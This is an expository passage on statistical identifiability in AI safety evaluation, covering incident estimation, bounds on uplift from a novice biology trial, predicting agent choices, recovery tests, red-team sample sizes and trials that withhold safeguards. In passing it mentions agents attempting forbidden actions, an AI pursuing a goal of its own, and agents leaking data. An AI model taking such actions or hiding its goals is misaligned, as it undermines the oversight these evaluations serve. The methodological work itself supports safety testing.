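Records kept whether or not anyone complains can narrow the interval. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) considers platforms where many customers leave no rating, and where satisfaction may affect who leaves one. A language model can still extract signs of satisfaction from the chat transcripts. The method uses these signs to tighten the bounds on the average rating, and allows for them being only weakly informative. A company could similarly search the transcripts of unreported sessions for incidents, although some harms leave no trace in a transcript.

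### Estimating the total from two lists

*Capture–recapture* can estimate how many incidents nobody recorded. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Suppose users reported 60 incidents, the company's monitoring software found 40, and 12 were on both lists.

1. Users reported 12 of the 40 incidents that the software found, or 30%.
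2. If the lists are independent, users also reported 30% of all incidents.
3. Their 60 reports are therefore 30% of the total, which is 60/0.3 = 200.

The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so this estimate implies that 112 went unrecorded.

Independence means that the software is equally likely to find an incident whether or not users reported it. If severe incidents tend to attract both user reports and software alerts, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if users don't bother to report incidents that the software has visibly dealt with, because the overlap is then too small.

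The two lists can't show which of these is true. They supply three counts: 48 incidents that only users reported, 28 that only the software found, and 12 on both lists. The missing fourth count is the number on neither list. If θ is the odds ratio between the lists, which is 1 when they are independent, then

total incidents = 88 + 112θ.

| Relationship between the lists | θ | Total incidents |
|---|---|---|
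| Each tends to miss what the other finds | 0.5 | 144 |
| Independent | 1 | 200 |
| Both tend to find the same incidents | 3 | 424 |

Every row fits the three counts exactly. Without an assumption about θ, the lists show only that there were at least 88 incidents, if all the records are genuine. A third list would let the company test some forms of dependence. But more lists don't help with incidents that none of them can record, just as more graders don't help with problems that all of them miss.

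The estimate of 200 also has a standard error of about 40, because it depends on only 12 matches. Matching errors make the estimate less reliable still. If the company had missed three of the 12 matches, it would have calculated 60 × 40/9 ≈ 267 incidents.

### People who succeed only because of AI help

A randomised trial can measure how much AI help raises the success rate, but it can't directly measure the share of people who succeed *only because* of the help, since no one is observed both with and without it. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that identifying this share requires strong, untestable assumptions even in a trial, and that people commonly misunderstand this.

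*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website that tests a new design and finds that half of the users shown each version click. The new design may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half of users to click who otherwise wouldn't have and stopped the other half from clicking.

To derive the bounds, divide people into four groups:

- *a* succeed with or without help
- *h* succeed only with help
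- *d* succeed only without help
- *n* fail either way

The trial identifies the success rate with help, p₁ = a + h, and the rate without it, p₀ = a + d. The share who succeed only because of help is therefore h = p₁ − a. The share *a* can't exceed either success rate, and it must be at least p₁ + p₀ − 1, because otherwise the groups would add up to more than 100%. Substituting these limits gives

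max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ h ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

Tian and Pearl (2013) derive the same bounds in *Probabilities of Causation* and prove that they are *sharp*, meaning that only stronger assumptions could narrow them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them internet access plus the leading language models of the time, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 internet access only. The main outcome was completing three tasks that model the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only nine people succeeded, four with a model (5.2%) and five without one (6.6%).

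With p₁ = 5.2% and p₀ = 6.6%, the share who succeed only because of a model is between 0 and 5.2%. Two extreme worlds fit the results:

| | Nobody needs the model | Everyone who succeeds with the model needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 5.2% | 0% |
| Succeed only with a model | 0% | 5.2% |
| Succeed only without a model | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| Fail either way | 93.4% | 88.2% |

This interval does not include sampling error, which is large because so few people succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the 5.2% success rate reaches about 13%, so the share who need the model could also be that high. The two worlds are very different for a safety claim, because in the first the models give nobody a capability they lacked, while in the second they do so for about one novice in 19.

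Of the separate tasks, growing cells showed the largest difference, with a success rate of 68.8% with a model and 55.3% without one. Between about 14% and 45% of people therefore succeed only because of a model. The lower end is uncertain because the difference between the arms narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059).

The trial also raises the earlier question about missing data. Thirteen people in the model arm and 12 in the other arm left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as non-completers. This is reasonable for estimating how many people finish when given access. But if everyone had stayed, the success rate could have been as high as 22% in either arm, and the effect of a model could have been anything from a fall of 17 percentage points to a rise of 16.

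### Assuming that help never hinders

If nobody fails because of AI help, *d* is zero and the share who succeed only because of that help is exactly p₁ − p₀. Tian and Pearl call this assumption *monotonicity*. It would turn the cell-growing interval of 14% to 45% into a single value of about 14%.

For the main outcome it gives −1.4%, which is impossible. With only four and five successes, chance could easily have made the success rate lower with help, so the result doesn't refute the assumption. A lower rate with help in a much larger trial would refute it. A higher rate would not confirm it, because help could still hinder some people while benefiting a larger number.

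There is reason to doubt it here because Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. A novice who would otherwise have followed a good online protocol could have lost weeks to these errors.

Information about the participants can narrow the interval without this assumption. In the website example, between 0 and 50% of users click only because of the new design. Suppose half the users are regulars and half are newcomers, and that the click rate under each design is 90% for regulars and 10% for newcomers. The bounds are then 0 to 10% within each group, and therefore also overall.

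Comparing groups can also reveal effects that cancel out in the average. If the new design raises clicks from 40% to 60% among regulars and lowers them from 60% to 40% among newcomers, the average effect is zero, but the design must have caused at least 10% of all users to click and stopped at least 10% from clicking. Kallus proves that the interval shrinks to a single value only if, in almost every group, everyone has the same outcome in at least one arm of the trial, which is rarely true of real groups.

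### Predicting decisions in a new setting

Testers face a similar problem when they watch an AI in one environment and want to know what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an AI that behaves as if it had a causal model of its surroundings and chose the best action according to that model. They assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment, and that testers know the AI's goal and have unlimited data from that environment.

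In their example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The new patients will all take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to a level that only 40% of the training patients had. Among those 40%, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The training data don't show how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure, so the calculation is the same as for blocked outputs:

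- **Treatment 1:** a success rate between 40% and 100%
- **Treatment 0:** a success rate between 20% and 80%

The intervals overlap, so observers can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match all the training data. Under the first, the success rates are 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0, so the AI would choose treatment 1. Under the second, they are 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0, so it would choose treatment 0.

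If 90% of the training patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the intervals would be 90% to 100% for treatment 1 and 45% to 55% for treatment 0. Observers could then predict the AI's choice. Watching the AI in several environments can also narrow the intervals. But if observers know that something about blood pressure will change but not how, they can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data.

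These predictions depend on knowing the AI's goal. Suppose the AI pursues a goal of its own and achieves it in at least 90% of the cases recorded as successes. The difference between the two treatments, measured by that goal, could then be anywhere between −64 and +82 points, instead of between −40 and +80.

The paper also asks how much harm the AI's internal model attributes to a decision. Here a decision harms someone if the outcome is bad but would have been good under a baseline decision. If *s* is the success rate of the decision and s₀ that of the baseline, Tian and Pearl's result gives

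max(0, s₀ − s) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s).

In the training environment, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. Choosing treatment 0 over treatment 1 therefore harms between 20% and 60% of patients.

The June 2025 text of the paper gives a different formula, with a lower limit of max(0, s + s₀ − 1) and an upper limit of min(s, s₀). This appears to be a mistake. If both treatments always worked, the formula would put the share harmed at 100%, although nobody would be worse off. These are the limits on the share who do well whichever treatment they get, the group called *a* in the derivation above. The paper's broader point still holds after the correction, since behaviour gives only a range for the harm.

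Behaviour reveals even less about fairness. Bellot and colleagues ask whether the internal model predicts that the same patient would do equally well as a member of another social group. The interval for the predicted difference is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so observers can never conclude from behaviour alone that the model is unfair or close to fair.

### Three responses to a wide interval

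The simplest response is to report the interval and compare it with the limit the decision depends on. If the company needs its assistant's harm rate to stay below 10% when the filter fails, an interval of 0.46% to 8.46% is enough to show that it does. If the limit is 1%, the interval doesn't show whether the rate is below it, and the company has to say so or supplement the data. One option, covered in the later discussion of repairs, is to switch off a safeguard at random where that is safe.

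A second response is *sensitivity analysis*, which varies the doubtful assumption step by step. For the filter, the company can vary how much more likely blocked outputs are to lead to harm than the ones that get through:

| Harm rate of blocked outputs, relative to the rest | Share of blocked outputs leading to harm | Overall rate without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5% | 0.50% |
| 10 times | 5% | 0.86% |
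| 50 times | 25% | 2.46% |
| 200 times | 100% | 8.46% |

The rate reaches 1% if blocked outputs are 13.5 times as likely to lead to harm as unblocked ones. Readers can then debate whether 13.5 is plausible, which is a clearer question than whether the analysis is trustworthy. Since the filter is supposed to block dangerous outputs, a factor above 13.5 seems quite possible, so the company shouldn't claim a rate below 1%.

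Researchers do the same for confounding in usage logs. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) tests methods for calculating bounds at six strengths of hidden confounding, from 1 (none) to 5. Analysts should fix the steps before anyone sees the results, because otherwise they can stop just before the conclusion changes.

The third response is to produce a single estimate by putting a prior on the unknown quantity, which assigns a probability to each of its possible values. If every value of *q* from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the expected harm rate without the filter is 4.46%. An analyst who expects about 5% of blocked outputs to lead to harm gets 0.86%. As with any collision, more logs of the same kind won't bring the two estimates closer.

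A flat prior isn't neutral either. Someone who doesn't even know the order of magnitude of *q* might spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of *q*, from 0.1% to 100%. The expected rate is then about 1.6%, just over a third of the figure from the first prior.

Data can still change an analyst's estimate of an unidentified quantity if the prior links it to a quantity the data identify. Suppose an analyst considers two possibilities equally likely. In the first, 0.2% of unblocked outputs lead to harm and 10% of blocked outputs would have. In the second, 0.5% of unblocked outputs lead to harm and 40% of blocked outputs would have. If the logs show that the rate for unblocked outputs is 0.5%, the analyst's estimate of *q* rises from 25% to 40%.

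But the logs contained no blocked outcomes, and the estimate changed only because the prior linked the two rates. Another analyst could link 0.5% with a *q* of 10% and reach the opposite conclusion from the same logs. In general, data can change beliefs about the identified quantities, here *m* and *p*, but not beliefs about *q* for given values of *m* and *p*.

A prior on an identified quantity is less of a problem. Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that shares information between tasks and participants. They estimated that a language model multiplies the chance of completing the three core tasks by 1.32, with a wide credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35, although the raw ratio was 0.79. But the trial identifies the effect on the success rate, so with enough participants the data would eventually outweigh the prior. The trial does not identify the share who succeed only because of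 the language model, so a prior would still influence that estimate however many people took part.

*Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) proposes automating the third response. It trains a neural network on a prior that gives some probability to every kind of causal model with discrete variables. The network predicts answers to hypothetical questions, which could save researchers from deriving new bounds for each question. Even a prior this broad determines which parts of the identified interval look likely, so a company that uses a prior should publish the full interval next to the estimate to let readers see how much of the precision came from the data.

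## Testing recovery by simulation and calculating the sample size

A quantity can be identifiable even if the planned study is too small to measure it or the planned analysis contains a mistake. Simulating the study can expose both problems before data collection. It is also the most practical check when a plan is too complicated for anyone to prove that it identifies the target.

### A recovery test

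In a recovery test, the tester invents a world, so that the right answer is known, and checks whether the planned analysis finds it:

1. Choose true values for every unknown, including the target quantity.
2. Simulate the data the study would record in that world, including its gaps and grading errors.
3. Run the planned analysis on the simulated data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times and record the typical error.
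5. Do all of this again at larger sample sizes and with other true values.

Suppose a harmful answer reaches a user only if the model writes one and the company's filter misses it. Let *u* be the share of requests for which the model writes a harmful answer, and *v* the share of those answers the filter misses. The share of requests for which a harmful answer reaches the user is then *h* = *uv*. The company grades only the answers that reach users, but it also wants to know *u* because it is considering removing the filter.

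The tester sets *u* to 20% and *v* to 10%, so *h* is 2%. The planned analysis is a program that looks for values of *u* and *v* that fit the observed rate, starting from equal guesses. Because *u* and *v* are interchangeable in the formula, the guesses stay equal, and the program always reports the square root of the observed rate as *u*. A second plan stores the unfiltered answers to one request in every 1,000 and estimates *u* from those alone. The typical errors, in percentage points, would be about:

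| Requests | Error in h | Error in u, grading only what reaches users | Error in u, storing one answer in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 6.1 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 5.9 | 13 |
| 100,000 | 0.044 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 5.9 | 1.3 |

The error in *h* falls to about a third with every tenfold increase in requests, as expected for ordinary estimation error. If the company grades only what reaches users, the error in *u* levels off at 5.9 points, because the estimate converges to 14.1% instead of 20%. Storing some unfiltered answers makes *u* identifiable, but the error is still 4 points after 100,000 requests. Reducing the typical error to one point would require 1.6 million requests, so for most purposes *u* can't be estimated under that plan.

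An error that levels off can mean that the quantity isn't identifiable or that the analysis is faulty. To find out which, the tester can restart the program from several guesses. If the program finds different answers that fit equally well, the data don't determine the quantity. If the same wrong answer always fits best, the fault is probably in the analysis.

If the tester had happened to set the true values of both *u* and *v* to 14.1%, the program would have recovered them almost perfectly, so it helps to include true values far from the program's starting guesses. A recovery test can't detect a false assumption shared by the simulation and the analysis. If both treat the grader as perfect, recovery will look excellent no matter how bad the real grader is.

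### Rank tests and profile likelihood

A rank test examines how each recorded frequency responds to a small change in each unknown. Near the true values above, raising *u* by one point raises *h* by 0.1 points, and raising *v* by one point raises *h* by 0.2 points. The tester puts these responses in a matrix, with a row for each recorded frequency and a column for each unknown:

(v, u) = (0.1, 0.2).

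The rank of the matrix is the number of independent ways the data respond to changes in the unknowns. Here the rank is 1 and there are two unknowns, so some combination of changes to *u* and *v* has almost no effect on the data. For example, raising *u* by two points and lowering *v* by one gives 22% × 9% = 1.98%, almost the same harm rate as before.

Now suppose the filter never blocks a harmless answer and the company logs every block. The company can then also measure the blocked share, b = u(1 − v), which is 18%. This adds the row (1 − v, −u) = (0.9, −0.2) and raises the rank to 2, so the company can solve for both unknowns: u = h + b = 20% and v = h/(h + b) = 10%.

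Full rank shows only that no *nearby* values fit equally well. Distant values still might, such as the mirror-image solution that arises with several graders. The rank can also depend on the true values. For example, if the model never writes harmful answers, *u* is zero and we can't estimate from the data how many the filter would miss.

If *u* is tiny but not zero, the matrix still has full rank, but the estimates may be very imprecise. *What can be estimated?* (Maclaren and Nicholson, 2019) describes a measure of this problem called the *condition number*, which is the data's strongest response to a change in the unknowns divided by the weakest. It sets an upper limit on how much a relative error in the data can grow in the estimate. In the filter example, the condition number is about 4 when *u* is 20% and 820 when *u* is 0.1%.

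*Profile likelihood* examines the whole range of an unknown, rather than the neighbourhood of one value. The tester fixes *u*, finds the best-fitting *v*, records how well the model fits, and repeats this for other values of *u*. If the company observes only *h*, then fixing *u* at 20%, 50% or 100% gives a *v* of 10%, 4% or 2%, and all three pairs fit perfectly. The profile is flat from 2% to 100%, which is the identified interval for *u*. Below 2% the fit gets worse, because *v* can't exceed 100%.

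A profile's peak can also be too broad to be useful. If the company has stored ten unfiltered answers and two are harmful, the best-fitting *u* is 20%. But a *u* of 50% fits about a seventh as well, which is roughly the usual cut-off for a 95% interval. With 20 harmful answers out of 100, a *u* of 50% would fit about four billionths as well.

For complicated models, Maclaren and Nicholson suggest a related method that needs no data. A computer searches for two models that have different values of the target quantity but predict data that are as similar as possible. If it finds two that predict identical data, the target isn't identifiable. This automates the search for a collision, so finding none is again only weak evidence that the target is identifiable.

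### Identifiable utilities that were poorly recovered

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, July 2026) reports a recovery study of a method for analysing the choices of language models. The method assumes that an agent has beliefs about how likely each outcome is and assigns each outcome a utility, meaning how much the agent values it. An option's expected utility is the average of these utilities, weighted by the beliefs. A third unknown, α, measures how closely the agent's choices follow expected utility. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it more reliably chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

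Choices depend only on α multiplied by differences in expected utility, so doubling α and halving every utility would leave all choices unchanged. Helzner removes this ambiguity by convention, setting the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1.

No such convention separates beliefs from utilities. A 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.4 has the same expected utility as a 25% chance of one worth 0.8. The trade-off isn't exact in Helzner's model, because one set of beliefs and utilities must fit many choices, but the two are still hard to tell apart with realistic amounts of data. In 50 simulated studies, the 90% intervals for α contained the true value 45 times, as expected. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were wide, and the errors in the two were correlated.

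Helzner then added choices between lotteries with stated probabilities. These choices don't depend on the agent's own beliefs, so they make the utilities identifiable if the lotteries are varied enough. A rank test confirmed that the 15 planned lotteries were varied enough. But replacing ordinary choices with the same number of lottery choices narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1%, which the proof of identifiability, though correct, could not have predicted.

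A common check on Bayesian analyses, *simulation-based calibration*, also missed the problem. It draws true values from the prior, simulates data from them, and checks whether the resulting intervals contain the true values at the stated rate. The analysis passed for every type of unknown in 999 simulations. But an analysis that ignored the data and always returned the prior would also pass, because its intervals would contain the true values at the stated rate despite being very wide. Testers should therefore check the width of the intervals as well as how often they contain the true values.

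Helzner also applied the method to two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model chose between insurance claims and between gambles on urns at several temperatures, which control how randomly it picks its words. Temperature had a detectable effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. Helzner draws conclusions only about α, which is sensible given the recovery results. Other data would be needed to support a claim about what a model believes or wants, or to separate its willingness to cause harm from its ability to do so.

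### Searching for an estimator by computer

A recovery test checks one planned analysis. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, have a computer look for the analysis too. Their definition of identifiability needs four ingredients:

- a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable error
- a confidence level 1 − δ
- a prior over the possible worlds
- a class of estimators to search, such as neural networks of a certain design

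The target is *computationally identifiable* if some estimator in the class satisfies

P(|estimate − true value| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability covers both the choice of world and the randomness of the data. With ε at one percentage point and δ at 5%, the estimator must come within one point of the truth in at least 95% of simulated studies. In most of their experiments, Bynum and colleagues trained a neural network on 10,000 simulated datasets with known answers and tested it on 1,000 new ones. No training run took more than five hours on a single graphics processor.

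Their first group of experiments compared adjustment choices on a causal graph where it is valid to adjust for neither, one or both of two variables. With 1,000 observations of yes-or-no variables, adjusting for both gave the smallest error (0.0425, compared with 0.0444 for neither). When random neural networks generated the data, adjusting for neither was best (0.902, compared with 0.922 for both). These differences are small and come without margins of error, but they illustrate how the best analysis can depend on the prior.

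A second group combined logs with experiments where a hidden factor affected both the treatment and the outcome. Adding experimental data helped considerably, especially when the hidden factor was strong, but using only experimental data gave worse results than using none. The experiments set the treatment at random to values between −1 and 1, while the group wanted to estimate what would happen if everyone's usual treatment level rose by one. A randomised test of a safeguard could go wrong in the same way if it covered only settings unlike those in real use.

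The third group compared average effects with effects on individuals. In every version of the experiment, the networks could estimate the average effect for people with given characteristics from 100 observations. They could estimate individual effects only if the data included paired records of the same person with and without the treatment and everything else unchanged. Simulations can provide such pairs, but studies of real people can't. When a test involves only a model, a tester could sometimes approximate them by rerunning the model with the same random seed.

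The individual effects also show why a failed search doesn't prove that the data are inadequate. On the same kind of data, one network design explained 47% of the variation in these effects and another explained 89%, because only the better one learned to match the pairs. Researchers who had tried only the weaker design might have blamed the data. Increasing the dataset from 100 to 1,000 observations could even make the estimates substantially worse, which must be a fault of the search, because an analyst can always ignore the extra observations.

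A successful search doesn't prove identifiability in the usual sense either, because the success may come from the prior. For example, one company tests only chats, while agent sessions make up 5% of use. If every simulated world has a harm rate between 0 and 2% in agent sessions, those sessions contribute between 0 and 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. An estimator that always adds 0.05 points for them is off by at most 0.05 points on that contribution. With enough chats, the search would therefore succeed at a tolerance slightly above 0.05 points, although the data contain nothing about agent sessions. If the simulated harm rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the best fixed guess would be within 0.05 points only about 2% of the time. Repeating the search with a much wider prior is a good way to detect success that depends on the prior.

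### Quantities that are identifiable but not estimable

Maclaren, in *Models, identifiability, and estimability in causal inference*, calls it a common but misguided assumption that every identifiable quantity is estimable. Maclaren and Nicholson give the full argument, which starts from three conditions that Jacques Hadamard set out in 1902 for a well-posed problem. A solution must exist, be unique, and be stable, so that a small change in the data changes it only slightly. Identifiability guarantees uniqueness but not stability. Real samples never match the true distribution exactly, so an unstable quantity can't be estimated reliably even if it's identifiable.

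Maclaren and Nicholson's simplest example is an average with no upper limit on the outcome. Suppose the company wants to know the average financial loss per session. In one world there are never any losses. In another, one session in a million causes a loss of $1 million, so the average loss is $1. The chance that 10,000 random tests contain no such session is

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ = 99%.

The tester will then report an average loss of zero. In nearly all other cases, the tests contain exactly one such loss, and the estimate is $100. No result from 10,000 tests gives the correct answer of $1.

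As with the rare triggers discussed earlier, more data would eventually distinguish the two worlds, and three million tests would probably catch the loss. But a $1 billion loss in one session in a billion also averages $1 per session, and three million tests would almost certainly miss it. For any sample size, a loss could be rare enough that the tests would probably miss it and large enough to dominate the average. Maclaren and Nicholson cite a 1956 proof by Bahadur and Savage that no informative confidence interval for an average exists unless something restricts the possible distributions.

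An upper limit on the loss is one such restriction. If no session can cost more than M, and two worlds differ in a share ε of sessions, their averages differ by at most εM. For a harm rate, M is 1, so a one-in-a-million event can change the rate by at most one in a million. The company could therefore estimate the share of sessions that cost more than $1,000, or the average loss after capping each loss at $10,000. Neither figure would measure the rare catastrophe, which has to be assessed with other kinds of evidence.

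Causal estimates can be unstable for a similar reason. In the earlier example where staff review 99.9% of high-risk sessions, each unreviewed session represents about 1,000 high-risk sessions, so one more or one fewer incident among the unreviewed sessions can greatly change the estimated effect of review.

### How many tests a clean result needs

If the target is a rate and the tests are independent random draws from the right sessions, the company can calculate the sample size without simulation. A system with harm rate *p* produces no harmful outputs in *n* tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, so

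n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For a rate of 1%, the exact answer is 299 tests. Rarer harms need proportionally more:

| Harm rate to rule out | Tests needed, all clean |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

These numbers assume a perfect grader. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful outputs, it flags 0.8% of outputs when 1% are harmful, and the company needs 373 clean tests instead of 299.

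The company should also work out how often a good system would pass. A system with a true harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, passes all 299 tests only 74% of the time. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 tests to rule out a 1% rate, but the same system passes 92% of the time. The company has to choose between these plans in advance, because the confidence level no longer holds if it decides to allow a failure only after seeing one.

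### How far a clean result should change beliefs

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, measures the strength of a clean result in a different way. It compares a system with an unacceptable harm rate *p* with one whose rate is lower by some factor, usually half of *p*. The likelihood ratio after *n* clean tests is

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is unacceptable by Λ gives the new odds. If *p* is 1%, each clean test multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. Halving the odds takes ln(0.5)/ln(0.99/0.995) = 137.6 clean tests, which rounds up to 138. Cutting them to a tenth takes 458. If the odds start at 50:50, the probability that the system is unacceptable falls to 33% after 138 clean tests and to 9% after 458.

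By this measure, the standard 299 tests reduce the odds by a factor of only 4.5. A system with a 1% harm rate would produce 299 clean results 5% of the time, and one with a 0.5% rate would do so 22% of the time, so a clean result is unlikely from either.

How small Λ needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unacceptable system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, Λ must be at most 1/100. Reaching that threshold takes 915 clean tests for a 1% harm rate and 92,097 for a 0.01% rate.

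The paper also calculates the lowest harm rate for which a clean result is useful on a given budget. For a small harm rate *p*, halving the odds takes about 1.39/p tests. With at most 100,000 tests, even a clean result can't halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. This limit depends on the chosen budget and standard, and the paper leaves open whether any particular catastrophic risk is that rare.

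Attacks by a skilled team can provide evidence as well as fixed prompts. Suppose the team succeeds against 90% of unacceptable systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unacceptable fall by a factor of nine, the same reduction as from about 4,400 clean prompts when *p* is 0.1%. But the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the team sends hundreds of prompts, because each prompt depends on the responses to earlier ones. The tester also has to establish the 90% and 10% figures by trying the same procedure on systems already known to be unacceptable or acceptable.

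One of the paper's main claims is that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. The arithmetic is correct, but the claim is potentially misleading because both results favour the safer system. A 1% rate should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and a 0.5% rate between two and three. With 520 prompts, a clean result outweighs a single failure that favours the less safe system only if the harm rate *p* is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

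The author, Bandana Kaur, works for APIsec, a security firm that may have a commercial interest in the conclusion that skilled attackers can provide more evidence than large benchmarks. Readers can check the formulas themselves, and the sample sizes quoted here are correct.

### An audit of eight test suites

The same paper applies these calculations to eight public test suites and discusses five of them by name. The two right-hand columns below follow from the formulas above:

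| Suite | Prompts | Highest rate still plausible after a clean run (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% between two models with 80% probability requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. The suites' chances of detecting that fall range from 15% to 59%.

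Ruling out a harm rate of one in 100,000 takes 299,572 clean tests, about 140 times as many as the largest suite has. Only the smallest suite is short by a factor of more than 1,000. The paper's introduction therefore overgeneralizes when it says that current suites fall short by three orders of magnitude for rare harms.

The audit uses only the number of prompts, so it doesn't measure the quality of the suites. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. A perfect score on either is weak evidence of how often a model produces harmful output, regardless of the figures in the table.

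The calculations also treat prompts as independent, although many benchmark prompts are variations on the same few templates. If prompts come in families of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the effective sample size is approximately

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, a suite of 520 prompts is equivalent to only about 274 independent ones, which is no longer enough to rule out a 1% rate.

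Repeated responses to the same prompt need similar care. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses (0.24% to 1.22%) were harmful. Publishing the number of harmful responses would determine the rate per response, but testing more prompts in the same way would not.

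## Repairing the plan and recording the result

If the search turns up a collision, the company can collect different data, add an assumption or change what it intends to say. Each repair has its own cost and its own way of going wrong:

| Repair | When it helps | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a measurement | The plan skips a condition or throws away part of the record | Small before the study, but sometimes impossible afterwards | Fuller logs expose more about users |
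| Randomise a safeguard | Risk decided which sessions got the safeguard | Extra incidents in the unprotected group | Harm to people who never agreed to it |
| Hand-label a sample | Nobody knows the grader's error rates | Staff time: 1,000 labels at five minutes each take 83 hours | The labellers miss the same harms as the grader |
| Assume more | Any collision | None | The assumption is false and the data can't show it |
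| Report an interval | The decision can tolerate a range | None | The range is too wide to be useful |
| Claim less | The data answer a narrower question | The company loses the claim it wanted | Readers take the narrow claim for the broad one |

### Recording more

Some tests of AI agents log only the forbidden actions that took effect. To separate attempts from successes, the tester has to log blocked attempts too. If forbidden actions take effect in 1% of an agent's steps and the environment blocks an attempt in another 3%, the agent tried in 4% of its steps and succeeded in a quarter of those.

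*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses this rule to sort agent tests. It includes a useful middle category for tests whose old transcripts can be relabeled without running anything again, because they show both the attempt and the environment's response. Relabeling doesn't work if the test environment let every attempt through, because there are no blocked attempts to find.

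*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends logging near misses, which are failures that someone catches before they take effect. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting them, but reporting is less standardised in healthcare AI and content moderation. According to the paper, private audit data from organisations that use a system gives outside researchers more direct evidence than public incident databases do.

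### Withholding a safeguard at random

In the earlier example, staff review some agent sessions, and review halves the incident rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% among high-risk sessions, the company would need to randomly assign about 200 sessions to review and 200 to no review. The unreviewed group would have about 40 incidents instead of the 20 expected with review, so the trial would cause about 20 incidents.

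The company can avoid this problem by studying low-risk sessions. Staff have time to review only 10% of them anyway, so the company can choose that 10% at random. The number of reviews stays the same, and nobody loses protection unless staff had been good at picking out the riskier sessions. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 19,000 low-risk sessions, 1,900 of them reviewed. This design doesn't measure the effect on high-risk sessions, which is probably what the company most wants to know.

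Whether 20 extra incidents are acceptable depends on what they are. A trial is easier to defend if the company doesn't know whether the safeguard helps, the harm is small and reversible, and a rule fixed in advance stops the trial if there are too many incidents. Consent is harder because users can agree to take part, but an agent may leak the data of someone who has never heard of the company. But a filter that blocks legitimate medical questions also harms people, and a company that never tests its filter won't know how many. If the harm could be severe or irreversible, the company shouldn't withhold the safeguard, and may have to accept an interval instead of a single estimate.

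The company could also switch the safeguard off only in a simulated setting. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) report that ToolEmu, which uses a language model to imitate an agent's tools, takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for a real sandbox (an isolated copy of the tools). But human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found as real risks, and that figure doesn't account for failures it missed.

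Li and colleagues also argue that less realistic tests make agents look safer. They compare a failure rate of 23.9% in ToolEmu with unsafe rates of 50% to 86% in OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real tools. The comparison is weak, because 23.9% is the rate for the safest agent in ToolEmu and the two benchmarks set different tasks. Still, a simulated trial identifies the safeguard's effect in the simulation, and applying the result to real users requires an assumption that can't be tested in the simulation.

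### Assumptions, intervals and smaller claims

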